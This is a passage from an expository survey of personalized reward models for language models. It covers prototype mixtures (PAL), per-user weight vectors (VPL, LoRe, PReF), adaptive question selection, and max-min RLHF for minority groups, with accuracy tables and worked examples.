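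More prototypes also make new users harder to place. Chen and colleagues simulated users who had one of several interests, such as art or math, and agreed or disagreed with statements about those interests. New users had to give more answers as the number of prototypes increased, because there were more weights to fit.

### Long and short summaries

PAL's best-known result comes from a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of machine-written summaries, where workers had chosen the better summary in each pair. Chen and colleagues used a version in which length determines the preference, with most workers preferring the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. They trained on data from the ten workers who had made the most comparisons, at least 1,000 each.

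Chen and colleagues used 31 other workers as new users. They randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest shorter ones, then relabeled their choices to match. They fitted two prototypes. The table gives the accuracy of each version with OPT-350M, a small language model.

| Version | Users in training | New users, 10 answers each | New users, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
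| PAL-A, language model frozen | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| PAL-A, language model trained | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| PAL-B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| PAL-B, language model trained | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Chen and colleagues compared PAL with a personalized method by Li, Lipton and Leqi that trains the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That method reached 91% accuracy for users in the training data but only 55% for new users, as did a version without personalization. PAL-B was about 36 percentage points more accurate than either for new users.

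Much of this gap reflects the information each method could use. Li, Lipton and Leqi's method gives every new user the same generic profile, so it learns nothing from each user's ten answers. The 55% figure is also a weak baseline, since a rule that always predicted the longer summary would be right for about 70% of these users.

The task is also much easier than locating a person in a value space. Every new user belongs to one of two groups with opposite preferences, and a system that has learned to recognize length could identify the group from a single answer. The experiment shows that PAL-B can find the two hidden groups and quickly assign a new user to the right one, but not that it can place someone between them or that ten answers are enough when people differ in many ways at once.

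PAL-A, the version with a fixed ideal point, does much worse for new users. It was right 90% of the time for users in training when the language model was also trained, but only 73% of the time for new users. Ten times as many answers raised accuracy for new users by only one percentage point. A shortage of answers can't explain the gap, since there was only one number to fit. The problem must be in the shared part of the model or in the fitting procedure.

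Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A may need more engineering. PAL-A depends heavily on the embeddings. With the language model frozen, replacing OPT-350M with another small model, DistilBERT, raised PAL-A's accuracy for users seen in training from 53% to 73%. The main results are therefore good evidence for mixing prototypes, but weaker evidence that a user has one fixed point that works for every prompt.

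### Images and color filters

Chen and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between two AI-generated images. On test choices that PickScore, a standard reward model for images, had not seen in training, PAL-B predicted 70.0% correctly, compared with 68.0% for PickScore. PAL-B has about 6 million trained parameters on top of a frozen image model, while PickScore has nearly a billion.

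But PAL-B had just one prototype here, so it gave every user the same preferences. The result shows that a small network on top of a good image model can work well, but it is not evidence for or against personalization.

Chen and colleagues chose a single prototype because they think the data contain little diversity, which they attribute to the raters' rubric. Raters disagreed on only 701 (5.6%) of the 12,487 training pairs that different people had rated, and on none in the validation and test data. PAL-B is wrong on about 30% of choices, so if those pairs are typical, most of its errors have little to do with personal taste.

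To create some diversity, Chen and colleagues built a data set called Pick-a-Filter. They divided 234 users into two equal groups and assumed one group liked cold, bluish images and the other warm, reddish ones. In half of the altered pairs, they applied the group's favorite color to the image the user had originally preferred, and in the other half they applied the disliked color to the rejected image.

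When the researchers altered every pair, PAL-B was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a shared model without personalization. The shared model can't use the color, because a blue image is the winner in one group and the loser in the other. It can still use differences between the original images, which probably account for most of its accuracy. Once PAL-B knows a user's group, the color almost determines the answer. This is a useful check that the method finds two groups when two exist, but the researchers again assigned the preferences. They also set some users aside as newcomers but report results only for users included in training.

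### Tests on people's own preferences

Other researchers have tested PAL on choices that nobody relabeled. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used two collections. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and PRISM contains conversations with a diverse international group, many about values and controversial topics. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions on which reasonable people might differ, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges did not all agree.

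They ran PAL-B with two prototypes and a frozen language model. They compared it with an ordinary reward model that treats all users alike.

| Data | Size of language model | PAL-B | Reward model without personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3 billion parameters | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 8 billion parameters | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| PRISM | 3 billion parameters | 56.8% | 61.7% |
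| PRISM | 8 billion parameters | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The Chatbot Arena figures are uncertain by more than five percentage points in either direction, but PAL-B is behind in all four rows. *P-GenRM* (2026) later found a similar gap on the same two collections, with PAL scoring 57–59% and the ordinary reward model 63–71%.

This doesn't show that personalization makes predictions worse, because the models also differed in other ways. Ryan and colleagues trained the ordinary model's language model on the full, unfiltered data, while PAL-B's language model was frozen. In the Reddit experiment, freezing the language model lowered PAL-B's score by 13 points for users seen in training and 17 for new users. Two prototypes may also be too few for hundreds of people discussing controversial subjects. The fairest test would compare one, two and more prototypes with everything else equal, but Ryan and colleagues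 report results only for two.

The amount of data also differs. The typical Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark had given seven comparisons, some of which had to be kept for testing. In the Reddit data, ten answers were all about length. Seven answers about unrelated subjects may reveal little about which prototype a person resembles.

PAL also did poorly when researchers judged the responses personalized with it. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), these responses beat the original model's responses 56–61% of the time, compared with 78–80% for variational preference learning, which computes a user vector from the person's earlier choices.

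PAL scored lowest in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where it was right 49–51% of the time, no better than chance. Ma and colleagues paired a response that met a user's particular requirements with a good response that didn't. But their data contain only one question per user, so they had no earlier comparisons from which to fit weights and had to adapt the method. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well PAL places a user who has answered several questions.

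These tests have not yet shown that PAL's success with assigned preferences extends to people's own preferences. They also don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the prototypes and how much from weak embeddings and too few answers.

### Users outside the triangle

Suppose a developer has learned three prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) in a plane where the first coordinate is length and the second is warmth. Every mixture of them lies inside or on the triangle they form.

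Nora's ideal point is (3, 3), because she likes long, warm responses. This point is outside the triangle, where the coordinates add up to at most 4. If her answers cover all directions evenly, the best-fitting position is the nearest point on the edge, (2, 2), with weights of 0, ½ and ½. More answers from her won't move this position closer to (3, 3).

The error can reverse the model's predictions. Nora chooses between a response at (1.5, 1.5) and one at (3.5, 3.5). Their squared distances from her true position are 4.5 and 0.5, so with the logistic curve she has a 98% chance of picking the second. Measured from (2, 2), the distances are swapped, and the model predicts a 2% chance that she picks it.

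Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to new users who fall outside the region the prototypes enclose. They suggest updating the prototypes continually as new users arrive.

The same limit applies to rewards. If the first response in a pair has a higher reward under all three prototypes, by 2, 1 and 0.5 points, the model predicts that every possible user prefers it by between 0.5 and 2 points. It therefore gives each user at least a 62% chance of picking the first response, even someone who has always rejected responses like it. This is exactly true of PAL-B, and of PAL-A when the mapping is linear. When PAL-A's mapping is curved, the users' region can be curved too, but the model still can't place a new user outside it.

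A user can also lie outside the triangle by being above or below it. Three prototypes span only a flat surface, so if people also differ in how much caution they want, most of them will lie off that surface. In general, K prototypes span at most K − 1 dimensions; the two in the Reddit experiment, for example, put everyone on a line segment.

The two kinds of outsider need different remedies. If Nora had taken part in training, the prototypes could have moved apart until the triangle included her, without changing the predictions for anyone already inside. Fitting a user who is off the surface requires adding another prototype or tilting the surface, and tilting it may make it fit other users less well.

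For a newcomer in Nora's position, the developer could allow negative weights. Weights of −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 still add up to 1 and put her exactly at (3, 3). But the limits on the weights would then no longer act as a prior, so the developer would have to add an explicit prior or a penalty on large weights.

### Different triangles, same predictions

Since a larger triangle can contain the same users, their choices don't determine where the prototypes are. Suppose the developer retrains the model and gets prototypes at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 8). The table shows how the two models describe the same people.

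| User | Position | Weights, smaller triangle | Weights, larger triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 |
| Priya | (2, 1) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Quinn | (0, 4) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |

The users' positions haven't changed, so both models make the same prediction for every choice these three users could face. But Quinn is a pure example of the third type in the smaller triangle and an even mixture of two types in the larger one. Priya's largest weight is on the second prototype in one model and on the first in the other. A developer who reported the share of users in each type would get different results from the two models, and the users' choices couldn't show which was right.

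Here the space of user vectors stays fixed and only the prototypes and weights change, so this problem is separate from that of linear changes, which can stretch or slant the space.

PAL-B scales each prototype to a length of 1, so the prototypes can't move outward without limit. When there are three or more, they can usually still move in other ways. For example, three evenly spaced prototypes in a plane lie on a circle of radius 1. The developer can rotate them together to any angle, and the triangle they form will still contain every user within half a unit of the center. The rotation changes those users' weights but not the predictions for them.

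The choice between triangles matters for new users even when it makes no difference to the users in training. Nora, at (3, 3), is outside the smaller triangle but inside the larger one, where her weights are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Two models that are equally accurate on Omar, Priya and Quinn can therefore make opposite predictions for her.

A developer who wants prototypes to resemble actual users would prefer the smallest triangle that fits, while one who expects new users with unusual preferences would prefer a larger one. With a larger triangle, however, the model could place users with few answers far from anyone in the training data. Testing the model on people left out of training can help with this choice if some of them have preferences outside the range of the training users.

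## Reward models with a vector for each user: placing newcomers from a few answers

PAL can't place Nora outside the triangle because it describes every user as a weighted average of prototypes. Other systems give each user a list of weights on shared reward functions, and some allow those weights to be negative. Their developers report placing a newcomer from ten answers, or even four. But most of the evidence comes from simulated users, and a careful recent test on real people found no benefit from the personal part of the model.

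### Similar formulas, different limits

Poddar and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, variational preference learning (VPL), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). One network, Q, turns a user's past answers into a user vector z. A second network, R, computes the reward from z and from e(x), the embedding of a response together with its prompt:

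z = Q(the user's answers)

reward = R(e(x), z)

All users share both networks, and only z is specific to each user. To place a newcomer, the system runs Q on the newcomer's answers without fitting anything.

In 2025 three teams independently chose the simpler formula w·f(x), where f(x) is a set of shared reward functions and the user vector w holds the user's weights on them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call this low-rank reward modeling in *LoRe*. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call it reward factorization, or PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call it a reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

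| System | Shared part | Personal part | How a newcomer gets a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | two networks | z, any numbers | a network computes it from the answers |
| LoRe | one linear layer on a frozen embedding | w, no negative numbers, sum of 1 | logistic regression within those limits |
| PReF | a trained language model | w, any sign, with a penalty on large numbers | logistic regression on chosen questions |
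| Reward features | a trained language model | w, any sign | logistic regression |

Fitting w alone is easy because every local optimum is also a global one. Learning w and f together is harder, and the result can depend on the starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore get their starting values by extracting the main patterns from a table of users by response pairs, much as factor analysis does with roll calls. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets provide.

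The limits on w matter for users who dislike what others like. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRe with a version that allows negative weights, using artificial users with conflicting tastes. With one shared function, LoRe gave every user the same ranking and predicted 51% of choices correctly. The other version predicted 89%, because a negative weight reverses the ranking. LoRe also reached 89% with two functions, because the second can be the reverse of the first.

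### Simulated users come in few kinds

Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 new users with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models have scored the same responses. In the most varied setting, each simulated user closely followed one of the ten. After nine answers from each user, LoRe predicted 93.3% of their choices, compared with 86.4% for a model without personalization. The simulation favors LoRe because each user's preferences were constructed as a weighted average of ten reward functions, with no negative weights.

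Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play 84 users, each with two traits such as preferring formal or humorous responses. They then measured how often a user preferred a personalized response to the original model's response:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% |

VPL gains much from the first five answers but little from more. Bose and colleagues also found that more answers barely improved its accuracy for new users.

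Barreto and colleagues set a harder task, in which each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful features itself. With ten answers from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices, and it did better with 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten answers in the prompt.

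One reason for these results is that n yes-or-no answers can produce only 2ⁿ patterns, so they can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of user.

| Simulated population | Kinds of user | Fewest answers that could tell them apart | Answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short summaries (PAL) | 2 | 1 | 10 or 100 |
| PersonalLLM, most varied setting (LoRe) | about 10 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with two traits (PReF) | 84 | 7 | 5 to 20 |
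| Thirteen likes and dislikes (reward features) | 8,192 | 13 | 10 or more |

A system can still predict many choices without knowing exactly which type of user it has. But the high scores come from populations in which a few good questions could identify every user's type. Nobody knows how many types of real users there are, and real users also answer inconsistently.

### What happened with real people

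The best-known dataset for this purpose is PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Because participants held their own conversations, they mostly judged different responses.

LoRe's most striking result was on PRISM, where Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for 643 new users with fewer than four answers each, compared with 61% for a model without personalization. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce this and traced the problem to the released code, which stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected response from its punctuation. With the bug, accuracy on held-out choices was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed it, accuracy fell to about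 59%, the same as that of the reward model LoRe starts from. The LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected its published accuracies.

Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 20 new workers from the Reddit summary data, using the workers' own choices. With 50 answers from each worker, LoRe was right 66–67% of the time, compared with 60–64% for the model without personalization. It isn't clear whether the bug affected this test too. Even if it didn't, the improvement was only two to six percentage points.

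To test PReF on PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many judgments of each pair of responses, so they gave GPT-4o the participants' profiles and asked it to choose on their behalf. After ten such answers, PReF's responses beat non-personalized ones 80% of the time. Because the participants didn't make these choices themselves, the result measures how well PReF learns GPT-4o's idea of them.

Eldagla and colleagues ran a more direct test. They split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation:

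reward for user u = (w̄ + δᵤ)·f(x)

Setting δᵤ to zero turns the model into a shared reward model, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much personalization adds. The model was fitted to PRISM and to data from 200 people in Community Alignment, a five-country study. Those 200 people made a median of 225 comparisons.

On Community Alignment, the full model was about 67% accurate, three points better than the reward model it started from. All of the gain came from the common part, and adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The deviations also made no difference for people with more than 250 comparisons, or when the researchers removed the penalty on large deviations.

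The researchers then held out 60 people as newcomers and fitted only δᵤ, from 5, 10, 25 or 50 answers each. This did not beat giving the newcomer the common weights at any of the four sizes. With five answers it was 1.2 points worse, because the deviations fitted noise.

People in these datasets may mostly agree, or their disagreements may be too inconsistent to predict. It is also possible that the method can't detect real differences. To check, the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users. Each user's own fitted direction predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a direction shared by all users. So the method can detect a strong difference with this amount of data, though it might miss a weaker one.

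The check doesn't show whether the embedding itself is at fault. Eldagla and colleagues used a frozen embedding from a reward model that gives everyone the same score. That embedding may have lost qualities on which people's preferences cancel out, because keeping them wouldn't make the shared score more accurate. Planted preferences can't reveal this loss, because the researchers defined them within the same embedding. Barreto and colleagues found some evidence of it in their simulation. They trained a reward model without data on who had made each choice, then refitted its last layer for each new user. This did no better than a model without personalization, while features learned with the users' identities did much better.

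The null result is therefore strong evidence against adding personal weights to a frozen, general-purpose reward model. It is weaker evidence about systems that learn their features from identified users. Testing such a system on PRISM participants' own choices would be more informative.

### Why the choice of questions matters

Random questions waste many of a newcomer's answers. In the logistic model, the information an item gives about a person's position is

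b²p(1 − p)

where b is the item's discrimination and p is the chance that this person says yes. Information is greatest when p is one half and falls toward zero when the answer is nearly certain. It adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a discrimination of 2:

| Cutpoint of the item | Information about a user at 0 | Information about a user at −2 |
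|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

For a user at −2, an item at 0 provides about one fourteenth as much information as an item at −2. Ten items at −2 give a standard error of about 0.3 for that user's position, while ten at 0 give about 1.2. It would take about 140 items at 0 to match the precision of ten at −2. A fixed questionnaire that suits the average user can therefore be almost useless for an unusual one. The same problem arises in the House when few votes separate its most liberal members from moderates.

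In a model of the form w·f(x), a pair of responses has no separate cutpoint. If two responses differ only in length, a user who cares a lot about length will almost always pick the same one. To make the choice uncertain, the developer has to offset the difference in length with a difference in another feature. For example, a user with a weight of 3 on length and 1 on warmth has a 95% chance of picking a response that is one unit longer and equally warm. If the longer response is also three units less warm, the two effects cancel and the chance of picking it falls to 50%. If the weight on warmth is already known, this second comparison gives about five and a half times as much information about the weight on length.

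The system has to estimate several weights for a newcomer, so it also needs to track how much it has learned about each one. Suppose the first eight questions were all about length, each with a 50% chance of either answer and a difference of one unit. Each question adds 0.25 to the information about length and nothing to the information about warmth. If the penalty on large weights counts as 0.5 in each direction, the totals are 2.5 for length and 0.5 for warmth. The variance is 1 divided by the total, or 0.4 for length and 2 for warmth, so the next question should be about warmth.

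PReF follows this logic. After each answer, it finds the combination of features for which its estimate of the user's preferences is least certain, then generates two responses that differ on that combination. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. But the questions can only cover differences that PReF's features represent.

### Finding a good response without locating the user

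*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a system that looks only for the best response to one request and doesn't try to learn what the user wants in general. It uses a general-purpose embedding and learns nothing from other users.

When a user asks what to cook for dinner, UserAlign first generates 20 responses. It then repeats these steps:

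1. Estimate the user's weights from the answers so far and take the response that scores best.
2. Among all the weights that are still plausible, look for the ones under which some other response would beat it by the most.
3. Show the user those two responses and ask which is better.
4. Rule out all weights that conflict with the answer.

UserAlign stops when no plausible weights would make another response much better than the current best. It is fast because it assumes that the user never makes a mistake, whereas a standard statistical method treats each answer as noisy and rules out weights slowly. In principle, five answers could find the best of 20 responses, because they can distinguish 32 possibilities. But one careless answer can rule out the user's true weights, and the system would detect the error only if a later answer contradicted it. Pădurean and colleagues consider the assumption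 of no mistakes realistic for short sessions on a single task.

They tested it with 960 paid participants, half of whom played a character while the rest chose for themselves. After answering the questions, each participant compared the selected response with the model's default one. The table covers only the participants who chose for themselves and gives the share who preferred the selected response.

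| Task and number of answers | Random questions | UserAlign's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Food advice, 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food advice, 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

A response picked at random beat the default only 42–44% of the time, so a handful of answers clearly helped real people. Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all. The largest advantage for chosen questions was nine points, and even that could be partly chance, because each figure in the table has a standard error of three to four points. The advantage was generally larger when participants played a character, whose preferences may have been simpler and more consistent than the participants' own.

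These are the most encouraging results from real users, but they don't establish that five answers can place a person in a value space. UserAlign starts again with each new request, so the user has to answer another five questions each time.

### Asking only what past choices leave open

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents MPG-DPO, a method that carries information over from one request to the next. It scores each response on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. Each time the user chooses, the method subtracts the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's, which gives a direction in which the user is willing to move. Past directions can be added together in any positive amounts to make new ones, and Zhang and colleagues call the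 set of all these directions a preference cone.

Suppose only correctness and clarity matter. A user once accepted a loss of 1 point in clarity for a gain of 2 in correctness, written (2, −1), and another time gave up 1 point of correctness for 3 of clarity, written (−1, 3). The method then considers two new pairs:

- The first response is better by (3, 1). This equals twice the first direction plus the second, so past choices already imply that the user will pick it. There is no need to ask.
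- The first response is better in correctness but worse in clarity, by (3, −2). Neither this direction nor its reverse is in the cone. A user who values clarity almost twice as much as correctness would pick the second response, and one who values correctness more would pick the first. Both are consistent with the past choices, so the question is worth asking.

For each prompt, MPG-DPO generates eight responses and discards any that the cone confidently ranks below another. It then asks about the two remaining responses whose ranking varies most across the possibilities left in the cone, and uses the answer both to update the cone and to train the language model. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of its questions that include responses the cone already rules out approaches zero.

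The measured gains are small. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the responses from MPG-DPO won 60.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a standard benchmark, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training on the same number of answers. Both parts of the selection were necessary. When the researchers kept the filter but picked randomly from the remaining responses, the win rate was again 59.0%.

The "user" in these experiments was Kimi-K3, a language model. To test personalization, the researchers replaced it with three other models, and MPG-DPO beat ordinary training by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the same benchmark. These results are weak evidence about people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between trained reward models' scores and human ratings of personalized responses, and the stronger AI judges did about as well as the reward models.

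MPG-DPO also isn't a method for placing someone from ten answers, because it trains a whole language model on the choices, in batches of 64, and learns more slowly without an initial set of labeled comparisons. Its cone could still help choose a newcomer's questions, because it works with five understandable scores.

The cone assumes that a user always wants more of a quality or always wants less. A user who prefers a particular length can therefore appear indifferent to length, as can also happen in a reward model that treats each user as either liking or disliking length.

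### For whom a handful of answers is enough

A newcomer who wants what most users want doesn't need to give any answers, since the common weights already fit. The answers matter for someone who differs from the population, but the model's starting assumption pulls that person's estimated weights toward the average. Suppose the average user has a weight of 2 on length, and the model assumes that individual weights are normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a newcomer always picks the shorter of two responses, in pairs that differ in length by one unit.

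| Answers about length | Estimated weight | Predicted chance of picking the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 1.23 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |
| 10 | −0.90 | 29% |

The model needs five perfectly consistent answers about length before it correctly predicts which response this newcomer will pick. If only one question in five is about length, the newcomer has to answer 25 questions. With a weaker starting assumption, the model would adapt faster, but a typical newcomer's careless answers would also distort its predictions more.

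A system that recorded its uncertainty could at least flag that its estimate for a new user is unreliable. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, existing factorization methods give each user a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. They also estimate each user's weights without using the pattern of weights across other users.

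An average can also hide gains for a few people, as in the example of the five senators. Eldagla and colleagues report averages for their newcomers, so their result doesn't rule out that a few people benefited.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a technical focus. Each answered 15 questions, then chose between GPT-4o's default response and a personalized one for 15 more prompts. Overall, participants chose the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. In the individual results, which cover 25 participants, some preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

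The shared functions came from 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, so they covered only seven attributes, including length, formality and humor. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that for some volunteers, changing these attributes could not improve on the default. The study also did not show volunteers responses personalized for someone else, which would have separated the benefit of knowing the user from the benefit of rewriting the response.

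More answers from a newcomer can't help if the shared functions don't capture a quality the newcomer cares about, such as whether a response cites sources for its claims. Negative weights help when a newcomer wants the opposite of what others want, but they can't add a missing quality.

The remedy is to include more people in training. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's average error in training and its average error across the whole population. With m people who each give n answers, the bound depends mainly on

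√((variation within a person/n + variation between people)/m)

For illustration, suppose the two variances are 0.09 and 0.01. At 95% confidence, the full bound gives:

| People | Answers from each | Largest expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.013 |

Spreading the same 10,000 answers over 1,000 people instead of 100 cuts the bound by more than two thirds, while collecting unlimited answers from the original 100 barely changes it. The bound would be lowest with one answer per person, but then the system could not learn how people differ. The bound also applies to the average over the population, so it guarantees little for a newcomer with rare preferences.

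Most tests draw their newcomers from the same population as the training users. Barreto and colleagues came closer to testing newcomers from an unfamiliar population. They used eight or ten existing reward models as the users and left each out of training in turn. With 50 answers from the left-out model, reward features matched or beat a model without personalization in most cases. But the reward models serving as users had all learned from pooled human preferences, and they agreed so often that the researchers removed every example with fewer than three dissenters.

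A newcomer can also tell the system about a preference that its questions would miss. Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, found that written user profiles contain useful information, but that reward models don't use it reliably. A developer who relies on these profiles would still need a few comparisons to check that the model applies them correctly.

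## Minority groups: who bears the error of a shared space

Suppose 90% of users choose response A over response B with probability 0.88, and the other 10% do so with probability 0.12. The majority's reward for A is then about 2 points higher than for B, and the minority's is about 2 points lower. A reward model shared by all users can fit only the pooled choices, of which 80.4% are for A (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12). It learns a reward difference of 1.41 and predicts an 80.4% chance of A for everyone.

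| Users | True chance of picking A | Predicted chance | Accuracy of always predicting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 88% | 80.4% | 88% |
| Minority (10%) | 12% | 80.4% | 12% |
| Everyone | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

The predicted chance is off by 7.6 percentage points for the majority and 68.4 for the minority, nine times as much. A model given each user's group could be right 88% of the time for everyone. Yet average accuracy looks good even without that information, and it improves as the minority gets smaller. With a minority of 1%, always predicting A is right 87.2% of the time overall, less than a percentage point below the best possible score, but only 12% of the time for the minority.

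If each user answers only once, the developer can't tell that the minority exists, because a population in which everyone picks A 80.4% of the time would produce the same data. Two answers from each user on similar pairs would reveal the difference, because 69.8% of users in the divided population would pick A both times, compared with 64.6% in the uniform one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a broader argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that choices between two responses may not separate hidden groups without extra structure or richer feedback.

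### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences, however much data it has. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on a reward model's scores.) With two groups, their lower bound on the error in a group's reward is proportional to

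ε(1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε is the distance between the two groups' choice probabilities. In the example, ε is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The product is 0.684 for the minority and 0.076 for the majority, the same as the errors in the predicted chances. A second bound carries the problem over to the language model trained on the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it only rules out an error of zero. If the groups hardly differ, the error can be small.

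Learning a separate reward for each group removes this error, but a developer with one language model for everyone still has to decide what it should do when the rewards conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues follow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
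2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Train the language model. At each step, find the group with the lowest reward and adjust the model to raise it.

How much the majority loses from this depends on which responses are available. In the example, a user's less preferred response scores 0 and the preferred one scores 2.

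| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A compromise worth 1.5 to both groups | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A for the majority, B for the minority | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With only A and B to choose from, the max-min policy gives each response half the time, and the majority loses half its benefit. If a good compromise exists, the policy gives that instead, and the majority loses much less.

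The first experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues was an easy case of this kind. In their movie review data, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive text and cared little about length, while 20% wanted short text and cared little about tone. A short, positive review satisfies both groups. The language model trained with max-min wrote such reviews, but the one trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority.

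In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the groups' sizes and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column is an average weighted by group size, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
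| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Minority accuracy falls by 28 points from the first row to the last, ending below the 50% expected by chance, while the average barely changes.

The max-min model also did well when GPT-4 judged its responses. Across three pairs of groups, GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's responses 56–60% of the time when it applied the standards of the group that was the minority in the other runs. A model trained with a single reward on groups at a 10:1 ratio won only 45–46% of the time, and the majority did no better under it. But the max-min model was trained on groups of equal size. Its win rate for the same users was only 2 to 8 points higher than that of a single-reward model trained on equal groups, and with about 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard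 error of about 7 points.

### Small groups and groups that are hard to find

Max-min has to learn the worst-off group's reward from that group's own answers, so it does badly when the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that max-min served the minority roughly as well as the majority only once the minority's share reached about 20%.

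They propose learning a set of shared traits from everyone's answers and describing each group as a mixture of these traits, much as PAL describes users. They tested the method on movie reviews and on math problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows how well the resulting language models satisfied the minority.

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Math, max-min | Math, shared traits |
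|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helps a small minority because the majority's answers contain information about what both groups value, such as a correct solution. On the math problems, sharing hurts once the minority reaches 15%, probably because the group then has enough answers of its own and the shared traits only restrict what its reward model can learn. The max-min scores for math fall from 0.239 to 0.137 as the minority grows from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

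Max-min also has to identify which group is worst off. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the number of answers sufficient to guarantee this grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next worst-off, so halving the gap multiplies the number by 16.

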